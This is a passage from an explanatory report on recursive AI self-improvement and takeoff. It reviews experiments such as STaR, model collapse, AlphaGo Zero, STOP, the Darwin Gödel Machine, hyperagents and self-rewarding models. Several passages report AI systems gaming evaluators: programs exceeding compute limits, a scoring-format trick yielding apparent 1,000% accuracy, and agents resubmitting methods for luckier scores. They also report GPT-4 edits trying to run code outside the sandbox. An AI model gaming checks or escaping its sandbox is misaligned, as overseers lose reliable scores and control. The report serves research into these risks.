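Swapping the revisers supports this. When DeepSeek-V3 revised Qwen2.5-14B's translations, their score rose from 64.8 to 83.1 in one round and reached 88.3 after three. DeepSeek-V3's revisions of its own translations scored 89.8 after three rounds, so the gap had shrunk from 21 points between the starting drafts to 1.5. When Qwen2.5-14B revised DeepSeek-V3's translations, their score fell by about ten points. The score a loop reaches therefore depends largely on the reviser, and it levels off if the reviser doesn't change.

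*On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that unaided revision settles at a stable level, across several tasks and in models that handle images as well as text. More rounds seem unlikely to change this. In the experiment Chen and colleagues cite, where models mostly reworded their own output, new information per round fell by 55% over ten rounds, but one outside check in the third round restarted progress.

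These gains also cost money every time, because the model retains nothing from one answer to the next. Chen and colleagues cite a comparison of 34 ways to use more computing power on an answer. The best result was 7.1 points above ordinary step-by-step reasoning and took about twenty times the computation.

### Training on one's own answers

Training can make the gains last. In STaR, a method that Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022, a model writes its reasoning for each problem in a fixed set. The researchers keep the reasoning that led to a correct answer, train the model on it and repeat. For problems the model got wrong, they show it the answer and have it write reasoning that leads to it.

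GPT-J scored 36.6% on a test of common sense when prompted with a few worked examples. After training with STaR, it scored 72.5%, almost as high as a model thirty times its size that had trained on the answers without any reasoning. On a separate addition test, it reached about 89% after 16 rounds of training.

The answer key supplies information that the model didn't have. But it covers only the final answer, so some bad reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck gets into the training data.

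Without an answer key, the model has to judge its own work. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a generation-verification gap that measures how much this self-checking can help. The gap is the average quality of the answers a model keeps after checking them, minus the average quality of all its answers.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 60 are right. It checks them and keeps 54 of the right ones and 18 of the wrong ones. Of the 72 it keeps, 75% are right, so the gap between its accuracy before and after checking is 15 points. If the model then learns to give only the kinds of answers it kept, its accuracy rises to 75%. But the remaining wrong answers are the kind it already accepts. Unless it has become better at checking, a second check removes none of them, so the gap is zero and the loop stops.

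Real models don't repeat their mistakes quite so exactly, but Song and colleagues found that the gap usually closed within two or three rounds. They found almost no gap on questions of plain fact, where recognising the right answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. The large gains on logic puzzles fit this pattern, because the puzzles are much easier to check than to solve. On some tasks the relative gap also grew with the computing power used to train the model, so a loop that has stopped for one model may start again, and go further, with a larger one.

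### Model collapse

A loop with no evaluator can make a model worse with each round. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second on the first one's output, and so on. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval building with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Rare material disappears first. Suppose each model trains on a thousand documents generated by the previous one, and on average one document in a thousand mentions a certain fact. There is a 37% chance that none of the training documents mentions it, in which case the next model never sees the fact and later models can't recover it. Small errors also build up, because each model trains on its predecessor's mistakes.

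Keeping some of the original text in the training data largely prevents models from degrading when each is trained on its predecessor's output. When Shumailov and colleagues retained 10% of it in every generation, the models got only slightly worse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that adding each generation's output to the earlier data, instead of replacing that data, also helps. In a simple statistical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if the data is replaced, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its first-generation level if the data accumulates.

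A reliable filter also brings in outside information, which is why STaR's answer key matters. Chen and colleagues conclude that a fully closed loop degrades, that practical systems don't have to be fully closed, and that nobody knows how little outside information is enough. Even a reliable filter doesn't guarantee stability. They cite a coding model that trained on whether its programs passed tests. The tests were sound, but the model's success rate rose and then collapsed within a single run, sometimes to nearly zero.

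Model collapse is therefore weak evidence against fast takeoff. It happens when a company trains on unchecked output and discards all other data, which a competent company would avoid. The closing of the generation-verification gap is a more serious limit because it applies even to a carefully run loop.

### Self-play

A fixed set of problems eventually runs out, so some systems write their own. R-Zero, from 2025, starts with a single language model and no human-written problems, although the model learned from human text. It trains two copies of the model in turn, a Challenger and a Solver. The Challenger earns a reward for writing problems that the Solver can answer only about half the time. The Solver then trains on these problems, treating its own most common answer to each as correct.

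R-Zero raised the average score of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on maths tests from about 43 to 48 in the first round, but only to about 49 by the third. Meanwhile the problems got harder, and the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%. The scoring rule stayed the same but worked less well, so R-Zero is a borderline case of a bounded loop. Absolute Zero, a similar system, checks answers by running code, so its evaluator doesn't rely on the model's answers to decide what is correct.

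AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, could evaluate the result of every game exactly, because the rules of Go determine who has won. It began with random moves and learned only from games against itself. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version by 100 games to 0.

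AlphaGo Zero's neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning. Before each move, a search program used the network to explore about 1,600 continuations, and usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. The network then trained to predict the search's choices and the winners of the games. This improved the next searches, which gave the network better moves to learn from. The loop ran for far longer than two or three rounds because looking ahead repeatedly restored the gap between what the network could produce and what it could recognise as good.

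The loop was persistent because the network carried over from one round to the next and helped produce its own training data. It was also bounded, because the rules, the search method and the training method never changed. The network could get better at Go, but it couldn't improve the search method, design a larger network or switch to another task.

AlphaGo Zero's gains eventually shrank. A larger version took 21 days to match AlphaGo Master, then the strongest program, and after 40 days it beat Master by 89 games to 11. In DeepMind's Elo ratings, Master was about 1,100 points above the version that beat Lee Sedol, and the last 19 days of training added only about 330 more. By then the program was already far stronger than any human player, so the slowdown made little difference to human players.

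### When gains leave the loop

AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games in three days, and each game gave an exact result. A loop that had to train a new language model to test each idea might get only a few results in that time. Fast, large jumps are therefore most likely where checking is quick and reliable, as in formal proofs or speeding up code. Chen and colleagues see the same pattern in their survey, where self-improvement has worked best with proof checkers, followed by software tests, then AI judges, and worst with a model's own confidence. They present this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law.

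A jump of this kind does not necessarily speed up research. AlphaGo Zero's skill at Go did not help build its successor, so in Burtsev's terms the share of the gain that survived the development pipeline was zero. DeepMind's researchers instead reused the method, adapting it to create AlphaZero, which mastered chess and the Japanese game shogi within a day.

Language models transfer more of their gains to other tasks than Go systems do. R-Zero trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics, but the model's average score on general reasoning tests also rose, by about 7.5 points. A model that learns to write better code by passing tests can apply that skill to the software that trains the next model. Bounded loops in coding and mathematics therefore matter more for takeoff than the one in Go, even if their gains are much smaller.

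But a useful gain can still be a one-off. Suppose a company runs a bounded loop on each new model, and the loop always speeds up research by 20% before it levels off. Research then stays 20% faster than it would be without the loop, but the loop adds no further acceleration after the first model. Larger models might benefit more, as the results on the generation-verification gap suggest, so the boost could grow to 25% and then 30%. If the company buys more chips to train them, though, the extra acceleration comes mostly from the chips. The acceleration becomes self-sustaining only if the faster research produces the better models and the reproduction number is above 1.

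## Experiments with persistent loops

In a persistent loop, each change becomes part of the system that makes the next change, so a good change can improve the search for further changes as well as performance on the task. Improvement in the search is hard to measure because test scores also rise when an unchanged system keeps searching.

### Skills and memory

Notes and small programs are the easiest things for an agent to keep. Voyager, an agent that Guanzhi Wang and colleagues described in 2023, explored the video game Minecraft by writing short programs, storing the ones that worked and calling them from later programs. Its library let it complete harder tasks, but a program for mining iron doesn't help an agent write better programs. Live-SWE-Agent, a system covered in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), changes its own tools while it works on software problems. This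 is a little closer to recursion, since a better tool for editing code could help the agent write the next tool.

Stored experience often doesn't help. Schmid cites PAST-Bench, which tests whether an agent's memory of earlier episodes improves its performance in later ones. In many of its scenarios, turning memory on brought no benefit. One reason may be that the agent spends time on notes that don't apply. If a relevant note saves ten minutes and an irrelevant one wastes a minute, memory saves time overall only when more than one in eleven of the notes the agent reads is relevant. As the memory grows, the share of relevant notes can fall below that level unless the agent gets better at choosing what to read.

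Research agents can have a similar problem. Chen and colleagues cite work on "scientific amnesia", in which agents' behaviour improved from one research campaign to the next but the agents didn't build up the knowledge of method that would make later campaigns faster.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

An agent's code affects its next change more directly than its notes do. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) tested whether a program could improve the code it uses to improve code. They began with a short program, the improver, which sends a piece of code to a language model, asks for better versions, scores them and returns the best. Since the improver is code, it can take itself as input. Its own score is the average score of the solutions it produces for some other task. The language model stays the same throughout.

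The other task was to predict the labels of new ten-bit strings from labeled examples, some of them mislabeled. The correct label depends on whether a hidden subset of the string's bits contains an odd number of ones. The improver's average score on new instances of the task rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement with GPT-4 as the language model, but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only three of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 produced an improvement of at least 3%.

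GPT-3.5 started ahead of GPT-4, at 65% to 61%, so the starting score was a poor guide to which model could improve the improver. GPT-3.5's ideas were usually reasonable, but its code for them was wrong or too simple. One type of edit randomly replaced text in a few lines of a program, which did little damage to short solutions but broke the longer improver. STOP keeps only its latest improver, so a bad edit carries over into the next round.

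These results are direct evidence for a capability threshold above which a loop improves a system on average and below which it makes the system worse. Suppose a helpful edit adds two points, a harmful one removes two, and the loop keeps both. A model whose edits help 45% of the time loses 0.2 points a round on average, and one whose edits help 55% of the time gains 0.2. The threshold in this example is 50%, even if models improve smoothly through that point.

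We can't tell from three models and one training task how sharp the real change was, because GPT-4 was much more capable than the other two. The threshold also depends on the loop's design. If STOP could return to earlier improvers, harmful edits would do less damage and a weaker model might make progress. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that, with a larger budget, better code around a weak model might overcome some of the model's limits.

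They also checked whether the improver had learned anything general by testing it on five new tasks. One of the better improvers, after four rounds, beat the original on all five. The gain was large on a type of logic puzzle (from 21.2% to 75.1%) but small on an assignment problem (from 20.6% to 22.1%). Some of GPT-4's strategies, such as keeping the best few attempts and building on each, resembled methods published only after its training data ended.

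The loop also kept changes it should have rejected. When computing limits were not strictly enforced, programs that exceeded them scored better, so the improver selected them. One program appeared to be more than 1,000% accurate because it returned its predictions in a format the scoring code miscounted. In a separate test of 10,000 proposed edits, 0.42% of GPT-4's edits tried to run code outside its restricted environment, compared with 0.12% of GPT-3.5's. A written warning did not lower either rate. In a persistent loop, later versions inherit any trick that scores well, so a flaw in the evaluator can do more damage than it would in a single attempt.

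Schmid describes a more recent experiment with a different loop design, HarnessOpt-Bench, in which an agent edits its harness and a separate system tests the result on hidden tasks. Across 111 runs with five models and four tasks, the results varied sharply with both the model and the task. The threshold at which models start to improve their own code may therefore differ for each kind of task.

### An introspection threshold

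*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a threshold that depends on how well a system can model itself. The paper starts from von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine, which contains a builder and a description of the whole machine. The machine follows the description to build its offspring, then gives the offspring a copy of the description.

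Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in logic, guarantees that for any computable way of rewriting programs, some program behaves exactly as its own rewritten version does. This makes it possible to write a program that works with its own complete source code. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use the theorem to construct a program that simulates itself for a limited number of steps, scores the result and edits its own description. They call this capacity for self-simulation "introspection", and conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with this structure.

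They prove, under their assumptions, that such a program can reach any other program through a finite series of edits. They also prove that a self-contained program can deliberately modify every part of itself only if it has a description of itself and a way to read it. But the reachable programs include worse ones, and no general procedure can decide whether an edit is an improvement. The theorems therefore imply nothing about the speed of improvement, and the paper leaves open whether a real threshold would be sharp or gradual.

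The paper reviews existing findings on self-knowledge in language models and includes no new experiments. Models can predict to some extent which questions they can answer. It is less clear whether they have special access to their own workings. In one experiment, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict the first one's behaviour, but a study of 21 models found no such advantage in their judgements about language. A deployed model also can't usually read its own weights, which are far too large to fit in its context. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conclude that current models have only "quasi-introspection".

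Whether a system can fully describe and change itself seems a poor guide to when takeoff might begin, because a loop can speed up without changing every part of itself. Human researchers improve models without a complete description of how the weights work, by changing the training, testing the result and keeping what helps. AI systems doing research could do the same. AlphaGo Zero improved for weeks without any model of itself. In the STOP experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both received the improver's full code, but only GPT-4 made steady progress with it. For agent code, at least, skill at using a self-description seems to have mattered more than access to one.

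### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites its code only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can supply such proofs for an agent built around a language model, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses tests instead. It also keeps an archive of agents, whereas STOP kept only a single surviving program.

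The archive starts with one simple coding agent. In the main experiment, the agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one that could only view or overwrite whole files. Each iteration begins by picking a parent from the archive at random, with weights that favour agents with high scores and few working children:

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + number of working children)

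An agent that solves half of the tasks and has nine working children gets a weight of 0.05, almost the same as an agent that solves only a fifth of the tasks and has no working children. The search therefore keeps trying low-scoring agents that it has hardly explored.

Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads a log of the parent failing at a task and proposes one general improvement. The parent produces a child by making this change to its own code. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. The best candidates attempt another 140. Any child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

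Over 80 iterations, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python software projects. In another experiment, the score on the full Polyglot benchmark, a set of programming exercises in several languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Useful edits included letting the agent view a file by line, replace a short piece of text instead of the whole file, and choose the best of several attempts. The line of agents that led to the best SWE-bench agent got worse at iterations 4 and 56 before improving again.

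Zhang, Hu and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which mattered. The Polyglot scores in the table are for a 50-task subset, on which the first agent scored 14%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

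The version in which the original agent makes every edit is the most informative about recursion, because its editor never improves. It still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of its 24 on Polyglot, so most of the improvement needed only repeated search with a fixed editor. The remaining 11 and 10 points are evidence that better agents made better edits, though 10 points on Polyglot is only five tasks. About 51% of the full system's children could still edit code, compared with about 33% with the fixed editor, so the improved editors also broke fewer of the agents they modified.

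The comparison doesn't adjust for cost. One run of the full system on SWE-bench took about two weeks and $22,000, while the version with a fixed editor cost about $10,000. That works out to about $530 for each of the first 19 points and about $1,100 for each of the extra 11. The fixed editor's progress had tapered off early, so spending another $12,000 on it might not have added many points. Still, recursion made each additional point more expensive in this experiment, whereas a takeoff would need additional points to get cheaper.

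The Darwin Gödel Machine is persistent, but it is also bounded because much of the system stayed fixed. It could not change the language model, the benchmark, the rules for the archive and for choosing parents, or o1's instructions for finding improvements.

The Darwin Gödel Machine also assumes that an agent that is good at coding tasks will be good at improving itself. This is reasonable, since editing an agent is a coding task, but an agent might solve many tasks and still produce modified versions of itself that perform poorly. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor, guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform.

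### Editing the improvement procedure

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, went further and let the system rewrite its procedure for finding improvements. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including itself. Zhang and colleagues kept the archive but removed the fixed step that told the agent what to improve.

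On Polyglot, hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine. The difference was larger outside coding. One task was to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers. The original Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0% in its median run, while a version that people had adapted to the task scored 59% and hyperagents scored 71%. The gap between the adapted version and hyperagents was not statistically significant, so the main benefit of hyperagents may be that people don't have to redesign the procedure for each new field.

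The meta agents built themselves tools for tracking progress. One tool recorded every version's score and calculated whether recent versions were better than earlier ones. Another stored a meta agent's notes on its experiments. The agent recorded that version 55 was accurate but rejected too many papers, that version 64 was better balanced, and that a later correction had overshot, with version 66 accepting 94% of papers. It then used these notes to plan its next edit. The improvement process itself therefore drew on this memory, unlike Voyager's library, which stored game skills.

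Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested whether the meta agents had become better at improving things by giving them an unfamiliar job, grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. They froze each meta agent and gave it 50 attempts to produce a better grader. The original meta agent achieved a median gain of zero. Meta agents from earlier runs on paper review and robotics achieved a gain of 63 percentage points. Transferring the meta agent alone gave a gain of 62 points and transferring the task agent alone gave 10, so almost all of the benefit came from a better way of making changes.

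This is close to the test that the Kimi K3 run lacked, and the result is positive, but the size of the gap is somewhat misleading. The initial grading agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and the paper-review agent had started with the same fault. The transferred meta agents may have learned to fix this, while the original one usually failed to do so within 50 attempts. A smaller gap would be more convincing on a task where the initial agent worked.

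The advantage also nearly disappeared in a longer experiment, this time with meta agents that could keep editing themselves over 200 iterations per run. Runs that started from transferred hyperagents reached 64% and runs that started from scratch reached 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both may have been approaching a limit, since a human-designed grader for the task scored only 67%. Alternatively, earlier experience may have given the transferred agents a head start without continuing to speed up their improvement. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

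### Training infrastructure

When a loop keeps a change to the code that trains language models, that change can benefit the model that makes later changes. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is the clearest industrial example. It uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores the results automatically and builds on the best ones. Schmid reports that it made one kernel (a small program that carries out a basic calculation on a chip) used in training Gemini, Google's main language model, 23% faster. DeepMind said this cut Gemini's training time by about 1%. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models, so the saving can feed back into its own development.

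The cut in training time is much smaller than 23% because the kernel is only one part of training, as Amdahl's law describes. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If that reduces total training time by 1%, the kernel must originally have taken up about 5% of it.

A 1% saving on a $100 million training run is worth $1 million, but it does little to bring the next model closer. A three-month run would finish less than a day early. If better algorithms were already cutting the computing needed for a given result threefold every year, a 1% saving would equal about three days of that progress.

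If Google found one 1% saving like this in every development cycle, training speed would double after about 70 cycles. If each gain were 10% larger than the last, doubling would take about 22 cycles, or 11 years with a six-month cycle. If each gain were 10% smaller, the total speedup would never get much above 10%. So gains of this size barely compound within a few years, even when feedback makes each one larger than the last.

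But if a company found a hundred such improvements at once, each making training 1% faster, they would together make it 2.7 times as fast, provided their effects multiplied. That is doubtful for kernels, because speeding up separate parts of the work can save at most the time those parts take. Better training methods could speed up training more, since they can reduce the amount of calculation as well as the time each calculation takes.

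Karpathy's autoresearch, which Schmid also describes, looks for improvements of that sort on a small scale. An agent changes the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for a few minutes and keeps the change if the model predicts text better. In about 700 experiments, the agent found about 20 changes that transferred. Together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, an average of a little over half a percent per change. The agent did not run on the small model it was training, so the changes did not make its next experiment easier. The loop would become fully persistent only if the changes were used to train the agent's successor.

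### Accumulation and acceleration

Persistence alone can produce large gains. If a company's loop cuts the cost of training by 5% every month, the cost halves in 14 months and falls to a quarter in 27. But the rate stays at 5% a month because nothing makes the savings larger or quicker to find. The rate rises only if each round makes the next more productive by enough to bring the reproduction number above 1.

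The longest direct measurement of an improver getting better in any of these experiments covers three rounds. It comes from STOP with GPT-4, averaged over five runs, and it measured how well the improver worked on another task rather than on itself. *Hyperagents* adds one before-and-after comparison. The Darwin Gödel Machine's score rose over 80 iterations, but that could happen even if its edits helped less and less. None of these results establishes that the gains grow from round to round, so they support a forecast of steady accumulation better than one of runaway growth.

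Any large AI company could afford a better test. The company could save the improver after every 20 rounds, freeze each saved version, and give them all the same budget on new tasks with plenty of room for improvement. If each version beat the previous one by a growing margin, that would be good evidence of acceleration within the loop.

The changes a loop keeps also need to remain useful when the underlying model is replaced, and the evidence on this is mixed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues took the best agent from their SWE-bench run and replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its score rose from 50% to 59.5%, while the original simple agent scored only 19% with the newer model. On Polyglot, where the search had used o3-mini to attempt the tasks, the improved agent scored 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, barely better than the original agent's 35.6% with the same model. Many of the edits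 from that search had probably made up for weaknesses that the newer model didn't have.

A company that replaces its models every few months could therefore lose some of the gains in its harness each time. It could keep them by training the next model on records of the improved agent's work, so that the gains become part of the weights. Schmid describes a project called Recursive Harness Self-Improvement that edits a harness partly for this purpose. Each full cycle includes training a new model, so it takes much longer than an edit to the agent's code.

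## Experiments that couple generator, evaluator and research process

A generator stops learning from a fixed evaluator once its answers are too good for the evaluator to tell apart. Coupling the two lets a better generator improve the evaluator in turn. Researchers have tried this many times since 2024, but they have much less often let AI systems improve the research process as well.

### Models that grade their own answers

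Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had a single model both write answers and grade them. They first trained Llama 2 70B on about 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each one out of five. For each prompt, the researchers trained the model to prefer its highest-graded answer to its lowest-graded one. The new model wrote and graded the answers for the next round.

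In the table, the win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to one from GPT-4 Turbo.

| Stage | Win rate | Agreement with human rankings | Answer length (first model = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After human examples only | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1.0 |
| After one round of self-grading | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1.4 |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2.3 |

The model became slightly better at judging as its answers improved. The human grading examples had already raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%, and two rounds of the loop added three points. The loop's training pairs contained no grading exercises. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model's judging improved because it got better at following instructions in general.

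The win rate rose by about five points in each round, so the gains did not clearly shrink. But the answers more than doubled in length, and automatic graders tend to score long answers higher. In a small blind comparison, the researchers also preferred the later models. Accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems, though, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues expected the effect to level off in realistic settings.

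Later researchers tried to strengthen the judge directly. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also grades its own grading and trains on the result. The researchers added this step because a judge that stops improving gives less useful feedback and becomes easier to exploit. But the same model writes the answers, grades them and reviews the grades, so if it can't recognise a mistake when grading, it may also miss it when reviewing.

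### How scores become self-confirming

*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied models that, like R-Zero's Solver, treat their own most common answer to a maths problem as correct. This works surprisingly well at first, even when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose the right answer is 12, and in ten attempts a model answers 15 three times, 12 once, and gives six other wrong answers once each. Training wrongly rewards the three 15s and wrongly penalises the 12, but rightly penalises the other six, so 60% of the rewards are correct.

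Training also makes 15 more common. Once nine attempts in ten give 15 and the other gives a different wrong answer, only one reward in ten is correct. The model has also stopped producing the right answer, so it has no correct attempts from which to recover. In Pan and colleagues' experiment with a small Qwen model, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80%, while the most common answer stayed right on only about 70% of problems. Measured by how often its answers matched each other, the model would have appeared to improve steadily.

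Chen and colleagues describe a more general cause in their survey. When the generator and evaluator share weights, they tend to share errors, and rewards based on confidence favour the mistakes the model is most sure of.

To break this pattern, CoVerRL trains the model to check reasoning as well as produce it. The model reviews the solutions behind its most common answer, and the system discards the problem if most of the reviews are negative. The model learns to review by treating its most common answer as right and its rarest as wrong. These labels are noisy but accurate enough to start the process. During training, the accuracy of the most common answer on the remaining problems rose from 75% to 88%.

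On one set of maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at checking its own solutions rose from 54.0% to 86.5%. Its answers improved less. Its average first-attempt score on four tests was 27.7% before training, 41.1% after training on the most common answers alone, and 43.8% with CoVerRL. For the two smaller models, training on the most common answers added 5.7 and 7.2 points, and CoVerRL added another 3.8 and 3.2. In this experiment, the generator therefore had a strong effect on the evaluator, while the evaluator had only a modest effect on the generator.

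### Judges that keep up

Some of a verifier's improvement only keeps pace with the generator's. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), the generator kept improving when the researchers froze its verifier, but the verifier made more and more mistakes on the new answers. Results were worse on all five benchmarks than when both trained together. *V1* (2026) similarly found that training a model to check its current answers worked better than training it to check a stock of old ones. Retraining a verifier to keep it as accurate as before prevents a decline, but for the loop to speed up, the verifier would have to become more useful each round.

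*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) is the longest run of this kind. It trains three models in turn: a Challenger that writes hard tasks, a Solver that answers them and a Judge that scores the answers. A Judge trained on its own scores would reinforce its own mistakes, so Chu and colleagues use pairs of answers that they can rank without the Judge. They assume that the Solver's answer is better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver is trained to answer well, and that an answer assembled from the Solver's work on easier subtasks is better than one written in a single attempt.

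The assembled answers give the Judge examples slightly better than those the Solver can write directly so far, much as search gave AlphaGo Zero's network better moves to learn from. *J-Zero* kept improving for at least ten iterations, while the systems it was compared with got worse after two. Its average score was 4.2 points higher than theirs on tests with checkable answers and 8.0 points higher on tests without them.

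The Judge was a reward model that others had already trained to score answers, so the loop did not start from scratch. The assumptions about which answer is better could also fail later. If the Solver becomes good enough that splitting up a task no longer helps, training on the assembled answers will no longer improve the Judge.

*VeriFine* (2026) shows more clearly how the gains change, because a fixed outside evaluator measured the system while its own judge was changing. The system, which reasons about physical actions, started at 60.6 and scored 67.7, 70.6 and 71.6 over three rounds, for gains of 7.1, 2.9 and 1.0. The second and third gains were each about 40% of the previous one or less, a steeper decline than in the required-words task from *Self-Refine*, where the evaluator never improved. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but coupling didn't stop the gains in *VeriFine*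 from shrinking.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) couples an evaluator with agents that edit their own code. The evaluator can change only at set intervals, so all agents within an interval face the same test. The resulting coding agents beat an earlier self-improving system on two benchmarks. The method also improved paper and proof writing, which no fixed benchmark could score directly.

A changing test makes progress harder to measure, since a higher score may only mean that the test got easier. *ImageRSI* (2026), a system that generates images, keeps its judge fixed within each task and retrains it between rounds. It also does not treat the judge's approval as proof that an image is good. Both precautions help, but measuring progress over many rounds still requires a test that stays outside the loop, like the one in *VeriFine*.

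Training an evaluator is not enough to create a coupled loop. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) trained a verifier, froze it and then trained a generator to use its feedback. The generator's first attempts improved even when the verifier was absent, but the improved generator did not in turn improve the verifier.

### The ordering of evaluators

Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by how reliable their signals are, from proof checkers at the top to self-assessment at the bottom.

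| Evaluator | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | A proof checker | Covers only claims that someone has stated formally |
| Execution feedback | Software tests | Faulty programs can pass an incomplete set of tests |
| Learned judge | A reward model, or a language model that grades essays | Limited by its own competence, and generators can learn to exploit it |
| Self-assessment | A model's confidence, or agreement among its answers | Tends to reward confident mistakes |

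The evaluators become less reliable from top to bottom, but they cover a wider range of tasks. A proof checker never accepts an invalid step, but it can't score a research proposal. A language model can score any kind of output, though less reliably.

Self-improvement has been strongest where the evaluator is most reliable, as in the bounded loops. One likely reason is that harmful changes accumulate. Suppose nine in ten proposed changes are harmful, and a harmful change does as much damage as a helpful one does good. An evaluator that accepts every helpful change and 1% of the harmful ones keeps about eleven helpful changes for each harmful one. If it accepts 20% of the harmful ones, it keeps almost two harmful changes for each helpful one, and the system gets worse.

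In this example, the loop improves the system if the evaluator's error rate is below about 11% and makes it worse if the rate is higher. A small improvement in the evaluator could therefore determine whether the system gets better or worse. Getting below 11% would not by itself make the improvement accelerate.

Differences between the tasks may also explain part of the link between reliable evaluators and strong self-improvement. Proof checkers and software tests exist for problems that are precise and take few resources to attempt, and both traits would help almost any loop. A fairer test would run the same tasks with evaluators of different quality. CoVerRL is a small test of this kind. It used the same problems as the simpler method with a better evaluator, and got better answers.

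Even a perfect evaluator only measures performance against the target it is given. One resulting failure, which Chen and colleagues call "frame lock-in", is that a loop can be accurate and stable while it keeps optimising something no longer worth optimising. Somebody has to question the target to notice this, and that is usually part of a researcher's job.

### Agents with a measurable research goal

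*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which AI agents researched how to fix bad behaviour in other models. People chose ten problems, including deception and giving in to a user's false beliefs, and picked several benchmarks for each. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about 30 minutes and shared the result with the others. A separate program scored every method, and the agents never saw its test examples.

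For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents hadn't known about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Sharing results seemed to help. In a single trial on one problem, the agents closed 23.3% of the gap to a perfect score when they could read one another's results and 17.1% when they couldn't.

For comparison, 28 experienced researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the problems, with up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the agents could test and revise their methods, while the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it overstates the method's performance. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.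 The result is better evidence for the value of testing many ideas than for the quality of the agents' ideas.

Agents that began with a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. This suggests that the agents didn't need much guidance once people had defined the problem and the score. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, most often an agent resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the 39 became the reported method for a problem.

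A smaller experiment came closer to linking one generation of models to the next. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to fix the same ten problems in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the retrained model scored 65% on a behaviour audit run by an AI. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

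This shows that a model can do useful work on a somewhat stronger one. But people still chose the problems and the audit, and Sonnet 5 could change only the data, not the training method. The experiment also aimed to improve the model's behavior rather than its research ability, and the improved model did not run the next round of research.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect this kind of work to slow down as the problems get harder. Some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so each test would take days instead of minutes. Capability research often gets faster feedback, so AI could speed it up more than it speeds up safety research.

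### Agents with an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions with no score to optimise. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about controlling the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when tabular data has changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs. The researchers who wrote the two papers set the questions and graded the results as they would a conference submission.

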